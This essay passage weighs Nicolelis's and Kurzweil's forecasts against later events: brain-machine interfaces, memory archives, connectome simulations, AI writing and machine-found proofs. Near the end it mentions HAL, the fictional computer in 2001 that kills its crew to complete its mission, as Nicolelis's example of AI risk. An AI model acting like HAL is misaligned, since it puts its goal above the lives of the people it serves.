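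Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, got better scores with monkeys. In one task, two monkeys in separate rooms moved an animated arm whose position was the average of their two decoders' outputs. In another, three monkeys moved an arm in three dimensions, each sharing control of two dimensions. The share of successful trials rose from 20% in the first session to 78% in the eleventh, and if one monkey stopped contributing, the other two could still reach the target. No signal went from one monkey's brain into another's; the monkeys cooperated through decoders and screens, much as video game players cooperate through controllers and screens.

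### The brain-net and the "mind meld"

In the 2011 excerpt, Nicolelis imagined a brain-net of billions of people and asked whether its members might "vividly experience what their counterparts feel and perceive" in a "mind meld". He placed this in the remote future, but thought it possible that our descendants would build such a network and share their most intimate thoughts and passions.

By July 2023 Nicolelis was describing brain-to-brain links very differently. In *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis*, the computer scientist Valdemar Setzer (2023) reproduced Nicolelis's interview with the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. In the interview, he complained that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had misrepresented his research. He said people would not exchange feelings through these links, which carry motor commands and other things suited to digital logic. Harari, he said, had written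 as if he were reading someone's mind, "which will never happen".

This describes the experiments accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with the book, because the interpretation Nicolelis rejected in 2023 is close to what he had hoped for in 2011. His theory in *The Relativistic Brain* may explain the change. If feelings depend on something that no digital machine can handle, a digital link can't transmit them. He could still hope for a mind meld through some other kind of link, but none of his experiments used one, and he made no exception for such links when he ruled out mind reading.

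### Storing memories

No experiment supports the digital archive of memories. A decoder needs examples to learn from. For a reaching movement, the computer had a record of the hand's position and could match it with the spikes. For a memory, it would need an independent record of what the person was remembering, such as a description or a film the person had seen. Memories that nobody is recalling would be even harder to decode, because neuroscientists generally think the brain stores them in the connections between neurons, which electrodes that detect spikes can't read directly. To fill the archive, people would have to recall their whole lives while being recorded, or a scanner would have to read the connections, as it would in the first step of whole brain emulation.

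A stored memory is not a mind, but the archive and the upload may need much of the same technology. If Nicolelis allows that somebody could scan a lifetime of memories onto a hard drive, his denial of uploading rests almost entirely on the claim that no computer could run a mind from the data. His later theory also limits what the archive could contain. If digital machines can store only symbols without meaning, a living brain would have to supply the meaning, as a reader does with a diary. Nicolelis could accept such an archive and still deny that minds can be uploaded, but it would preserve much less than the "irreplaceable, first-person narrative" he wanted to save.

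Setzer rejects the archive altogether, arguing that transferring memories would require knowing the brain's digital code, which nobody knows and which he suspects does not exist. But in the monkey experiments, a decoder extracted useful information without anyone knowing such a code, so his objection does not rule out a partial record.

### Decoding a brain and simulating one

None of these experiments shows whether a computer can simulate a brain. The decoders are themselves algorithms, and a simple one was enough to predict most of the variation in a monkey's hand position. But a decoder only predicts a few numbers from the activity of a living brain, and does not have to reproduce the processes that generated that activity. The variation it fails to predict isn't evidence that simulation is impossible, because Nicolelis recorded only a few hundred of a monkey's billions of neurons. The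 finding that brains adapt to new tools doesn't support his case either, since artificial neural networks also change with experience.

Pais-Vieira and colleagues suggested that a network of linked brains could become an "organic computer" able to solve problems that no Turing machine can. In their experiment, rats chose between two levers, and an ordinary computer calculated the pulses that linked their brains. Linking brains would not by itself create the ability to solve such problems, because a Turing machine that could simulate each brain and each link could also simulate the whole network. At least one brain or link would already have to be non-computable.

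Kawato drew the opposite conclusion from the same line of research. He wanted to understand the brain "by creating the brain", and planned to run software models of brain functions in humanoid robots such as the one Idoya drove. He and Nicolelis disagreed about whether anyone can build a brain, but they could work together on the 2008 experiment because it did not depend on the answer.

### Two ways of merging with machines

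Kurzweil also wants to connect brains to computers. In September 2026 he became a product and vision adviser to Subsense, a Silicon Valley company working on a brain-machine interface that needs no surgery. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that users would inhale tiny particles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles in the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company was still testing components and experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, because external devices slow people's access to AI.

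Nicolelis had imagined something similar in 2011, when he wrote that people would start programs and write memos using only their brain activity. He said the main obstacle was the lack of a noninvasive way to read the brain. He and Kurzweil agree on much about brain-machine interfaces.

Nicolelis and Kurzweil still disagree about whether the brain or the machine will direct the other. In Nicolelis's experiments, the animal acts and the machine follows, but the machine can do a large share of the work, as Kawato's robot would in keeping its balance. Doing more of the work would not put the machine in charge, just as a driver still directs an engine far more powerful than his legs. Kurzweil could therefore be right that the artificial part will do most of the thinking, and Nicolelis right that it will remain a tool. Their views would conflict if the artificial part began to choose the goals.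 Experiments with a cursor or a robot arm cannot show whether that will happen, because their decoders had no goals of their own.

The other disagreement is about whether a machine could ever replace the biological brain. Nicolelis's devices bypass the spinal cord, extend the body or add a source of information, but they all need a living brain to work. A digital device that took over the job of a damaged brain region would be a better test. The more of the brain such devices could replace without loss of ability, the harder it would be to argue that the brain does something no computer can.

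## How both men's predictions compare with events since 2011

Two of Nicolelis's 2011 predictions have a deadline of 2031. He wrote that over the next two decades brain-machine interfaces would "likely begin" to restore lost functions to millions of people who could not hear, see, touch, grasp, walk or talk. He was also confident that within 20 years somebody would find a noninvasive way to read enough brain activity for everyday computing. His prediction that uploading will never happen has no deadline, so only a working upload could settle it. Kurzweil's first major date, 2029, is three years away.

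### Implanted interfaces

In 2011 Nicolelis described conversing through brain waves alone as an "unimaginable task". One man has since come close to doing it nearly every day. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. A synthetic version of his old voice can then read the sentence aloud.

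Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. When he repeated words from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of them right. But in everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and called 26% mostly correct. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and that earlier trials reached at most 78, with a much smaller vocabulary.

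Nicolelis thought a practical interface would need to record tens of thousands of neurons. That may still be true of the full-body robotic suit he had in mind, but speech clearly needs fewer. Even if each of the 256 electrodes picked up several neurons, the total would be far lower. Software makes up for some of the missing neurons by using a language model to predict which words are likely to follow one another. The most accurate version of the decoder used a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, so some of the best evidence for Nicolelis's 2011 optimism depends on technology he now dismisses as a deception.

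He also wanted recordings to stay stable for at least a decade without surgical repair. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a review of neurological rehabilitation, mentions a person with late-stage ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns that the groups studied are small and long-term monitoring is incomplete.

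Nicolelis's third requirement was a wireless implant that sent its signals to a unit the size of a cell phone. The man with ALS has wires running through his skin to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system. Elon Musk's company Neuralink has a wireless implant. Vance recounts in *The Merge* that a man paralyzed from the neck down received the first one in January 2024 and can move a cursor with it. In 2026, Paradromics, another American company, began human trials of a wireless implant for speech.

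Very few people have any of these devices. Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, found that no regulator had approved one for the market, although trials had been running since 1998. Blackrock Neurotech, a device maker, puts the number of participants at 67 in its summary of that review, which has the same title. China approved the first device, NEO, on March 13, 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant that July (王 (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*). NEO has only eight electrodes, which sit above the brain's outer membrane, and it controls a robotic glove. According to a report in Taiwan, all 32 trial patients could use it to grasp objects (康 (2026), in *中國腦機介面率先商用獲准 領先馬斯克 Neuralink*). In the United States, Neuralink's implant is still experimental. The company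 has had more than 30 participants and in November 2026 received permission for the kind of late-stage trial that can lead to approval (Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

These counts total about 130 people, though some people may be counted more than once and some trials are certainly missing. Nicolelis was right that interfaces would begin to restore speech and grasping, but reaching millions of people by 2031 looks impossible.

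Nicolelis expected paralyzed people to walk by controlling a robotic suit with their brains. In *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (2023), Lorach, Courtine and colleagues instead connected implants over a paralyzed man's motor cortex to a stimulator on his spinal cord. He could stand, walk and climb stairs without a robotic suit, and he kept some of the improvement when the device was off.

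### Reading the brain from outside

Noninvasive reading is much further behind. The best results come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields that neurons produce. In *MEG2text*, Yang and Duan (2026), who work at a company called Uploading Inc., tested a system that ranks the words a person's brain activity might correspond to. The right word was among its top ten guesses 64% of the time, up from 47% for an earlier system.

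Producing a top-ten list is much easier than reconstructing a sentence. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) cites a test in which a decoder, given ten hours of MEG recordings from each participant, got about 66% of the characters wrong when reconstructing the sentences they were hearing. Limiting the vocabulary makes the problem easier. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) uses 200 simple sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for water, with a vocabulary of 92 words.

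MEG also needs a bulky scanner in a room shielded from outside magnetic fields, so it can't be used on the move. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, is portable but gives a poorer signal. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) cites a comparison in which a decoder that matched brain activity to speech put the right answer in its top ten 71% of the time with MEG and 26% with EEG. Decoders are improving quickly, and five years remain, but this forecast will probably fail unless somebody builds a much better sensor.

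### Maps and simulations of brains

When Nicolelis attacked brain emulation in 2015, his main target was the Human Brain Project, as Miles noted. The European Union had promised the project a billion euros, and its founder wanted to model the brain in a supercomputer. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Nicolelis was right about it, but so were many neuroscientists who thought it was unrealistic and didn't share his belief that the brain is non-computable.

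Researchers have got furthest with small animals. In 2024 Dorkenwald and colleagues, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped a fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. The same year, Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each simulated neuron follows a rule of roughly this form:

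τ dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + input

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting level and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and passes a signal to the neurons it connects to. Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, and the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on real flies supported these predictions.

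The simulation has no electromagnetic fields, which are essential to how brains work according to the theory in *The Relativistic Brain*. It still got part of a fly's behavior right from a wiring map and one crude rule. That is only weak evidence against Nicolelis, because his theory is mainly about sensation and consciousness in complex brains, and feeding is close to a reflex. The model also leaves out learning and most of the brain's chemical signaling, so it is a useful model of some circuits in a fly but not an uploaded fly.

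In mammals, the detailed maps cover only tiny pieces of brain tissue. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped about a cubic millimeter of a mouse's brain, containing some 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. It also recorded tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. That year, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They based its wiring largely on data combined from many animals, so the simulation doesn't reproduce any particular mouse's cortex.

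The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. The first complete map of an animal's nervous system, published in 1986, was of a worm with 302 neurons. Going from the worm to the fly took 38 years, during which the number of neurons mapped doubled nearly nine times, or once every 4.3 years. Reaching the human brain would take 19 more doublings. By a rough extrapolation, that would happen around 2107 at the same rate, or in 2043 if the number doubled every year, as Kurzweil expects of information technology. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and a map is only the first step in an emulation. In 2015 Miles reported that Winfried Denk, a neuroscientist who invented a brain-mapping technique, thought a method for making a digital replica of a person's mind might be about 40 years away.

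The slow progress doesn't support Nicolelis's claim that computers will never simulate a brain, because a brain that is computable but extremely complicated would produce the same record. He would have better evidence if researchers measured everything that seemed relevant in a fly, simulated it accurately, and kept getting the wrong behavior no matter what they tried.

### Intuition, metaphor and irony

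Nicolelis's 2015 predictions about machine intelligence are easier to test. He told Miles that a computer "will never produce intuition" and that text written by one would be dry, with no metaphors, no second meanings, "and so no irony".

The prediction about text was wrong. Any current chatbot will produce a metaphor or an ironic remark on request, so the remaining question is the quality of the writing. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) mixed poems by famous poets with imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Porter and Machery think readers preferred the imitations partly because they were easier to understand, which gives some support to Nicolelis's complaint that machine prose would be "less rich".

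Even expert readers can prefer a model's writing to a person's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and trained writers to imitate award-winning authors. Experts strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only written instructions, but they preferred the model's versions once it had been further trained on an author's complete works.

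Intuition is harder to define. Nicolelis's example was mathematics, and he cited Gödel as having shown that mathematicians need intuition. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the community behind the Lean proof-checking software, certified it as correct the next day.

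A computer can check a proof mechanically, but it can't find a hard one by trying everything. If ten moves look plausible at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible 50-step arguments. Whoever finds the proof has to judge which few are worth pursuing, and mathematicians usually credit that judgment to intuition.

Alpöge guided the approach, so a defender of Nicolelis could reply that he supplied the intuition. But Alpöge also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The reply is weaker for the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether every operator of a certain kind maps some smaller part of an infinite-dimensional space into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*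 (2026), from the outlet Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an AI model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it.

If Nicolelis said that the machines found these proofs without intuition, he would be conceding that some of the hardest mathematics doesn't require it, and his appeal to Gödel would no longer support his argument. He could instead define intuition as a conscious feeling. No machine proof could then refute his claim, but the claim would no longer be about what machines can do.

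These results take away one of Nicolelis's arguments. In the 2023 interview that Setzer reproduced, he listed intelligence, intuition and creativity among the mind's non-computable phenomena. Language models run on ordinary digital computers, so everything they do is computable, and he can no longer use any ability they acquire as an example. The proofs don't show that anyone can copy a brain, since Claude isn't a copy of anybody's. They also don't show that a machine is conscious. In *Fortune*'s collection of opinions, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects that many researchers will soon consider AI systems serious candidates for consciousness, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says they are not conscious.

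### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 looks safe, at least for short conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil set himself a harder test in a 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Each judge interviews every candidate for two hours, which could give an expert who knows how models fail enough time to find signs of a machine.

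Kurzweil's wider prediction of human-level intelligence is harder to score, because machines have reached that level in some areas long before others. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that models complete half the time. On largely software tasks, that length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. But Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the better model achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Kurzweil expects machines to improve themselves after 2029, so this result matters more to his later dates than another solved math problem does.

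Kurzweil was mostly wrong about how machines would reach their current abilities. In 2005 he expected their software to come largely from reverse engineering the brain. Engineers instead trained artificial neural networks, which are only loosely modeled on real neurons, on enormous amounts of text. So even if Nicolelis is right that nobody can reverse engineer the brain, machines could still overtake people.

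Kurzweil has become vaguer about merging with machines. In the *Fortune* collection he describes putting language and purpose inside a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are", and says it has already happened. If using a chatbot counts as merging, the forecast can hardly fail. His 2024 book was more definite, predicting that people will connect the neocortex to the cloud during the 2030s. That would require an enormous advance, because today's implants mostly let paralyzed people type, talk or move a cursor.

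### Nicolelis on AI since 2023

Nicolelis has become more hostile to AI as it has improved. In the 2023 interview he called it neither intelligent nor artificial. He said it isn't artificial because people made it, but Setzer points out that "artificial" means made by people. He had a more serious reason for denying that it is intelligent, which is that he defines intelligence as a product of natural selection that emerges when organisms interact with their environment and one another. He said a chess program could not survive a night in the stadium of Palmeiras, a São Paulo football club. By this definition no computer program could be intelligent, however many theorems it proved, so his definition doesn't help predict what programs will be able to do.

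He agreed in the same interview that language models are "statistical parrots", but he also called the risks of AI "tremendous". His example was HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which kills its crew because nobody had told it that completing the mission didn't justify killing them. Many AI safety researchers have a similar worry, and HAL wouldn't need to be conscious or resemble a brain to act this way.

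By 2026 Nicolelis was talking mostly about money and power. In November 2025 he had predicted that the AI bubble was about to burst (Santos (2025), in *Nicolelis*). A year later the result was mixed. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported, but in November Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. In June 2026 he accused AI's "overlords" of wanting to replace democracy with a global technocratic monarchy (Santos (2026), in *“A democracia representativa está morrendo no mundo todo”, alerta Miguel Nicolelis*). He also warned that AI could leave people unable to create their own future (Brasil 247 (2026), in *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil*).

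That August he described the industry's sales pitch as "marketing of fear" (Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026)). He argued that companies make themselves sound powerful and attract investors by claiming to be creating a god. This doesn't quite contradict his example of HAL, since a company can exaggerate a real danger. But his claim that AI makes no difference to ordinary people's lives contradicts his complaints that it is wiping out jobs in journalism and illustration and weakening its users' memories.

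Nicolelis still holds that the brain is not a computer, and told a conference in São Paulo in September 2026 that it "never was and never will be" (Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026)). His view of the companies building the machines has changed. In 2011 he looked forward to the age of machines with "blunt optimism", and cited the brain-machine divisions at Intel, Google and Microsoft as a sign that his ideas were not far-fetched. He still insists that he isn't a pessimist or against technology, and points out that he has used and developed artificial neural networks himself.
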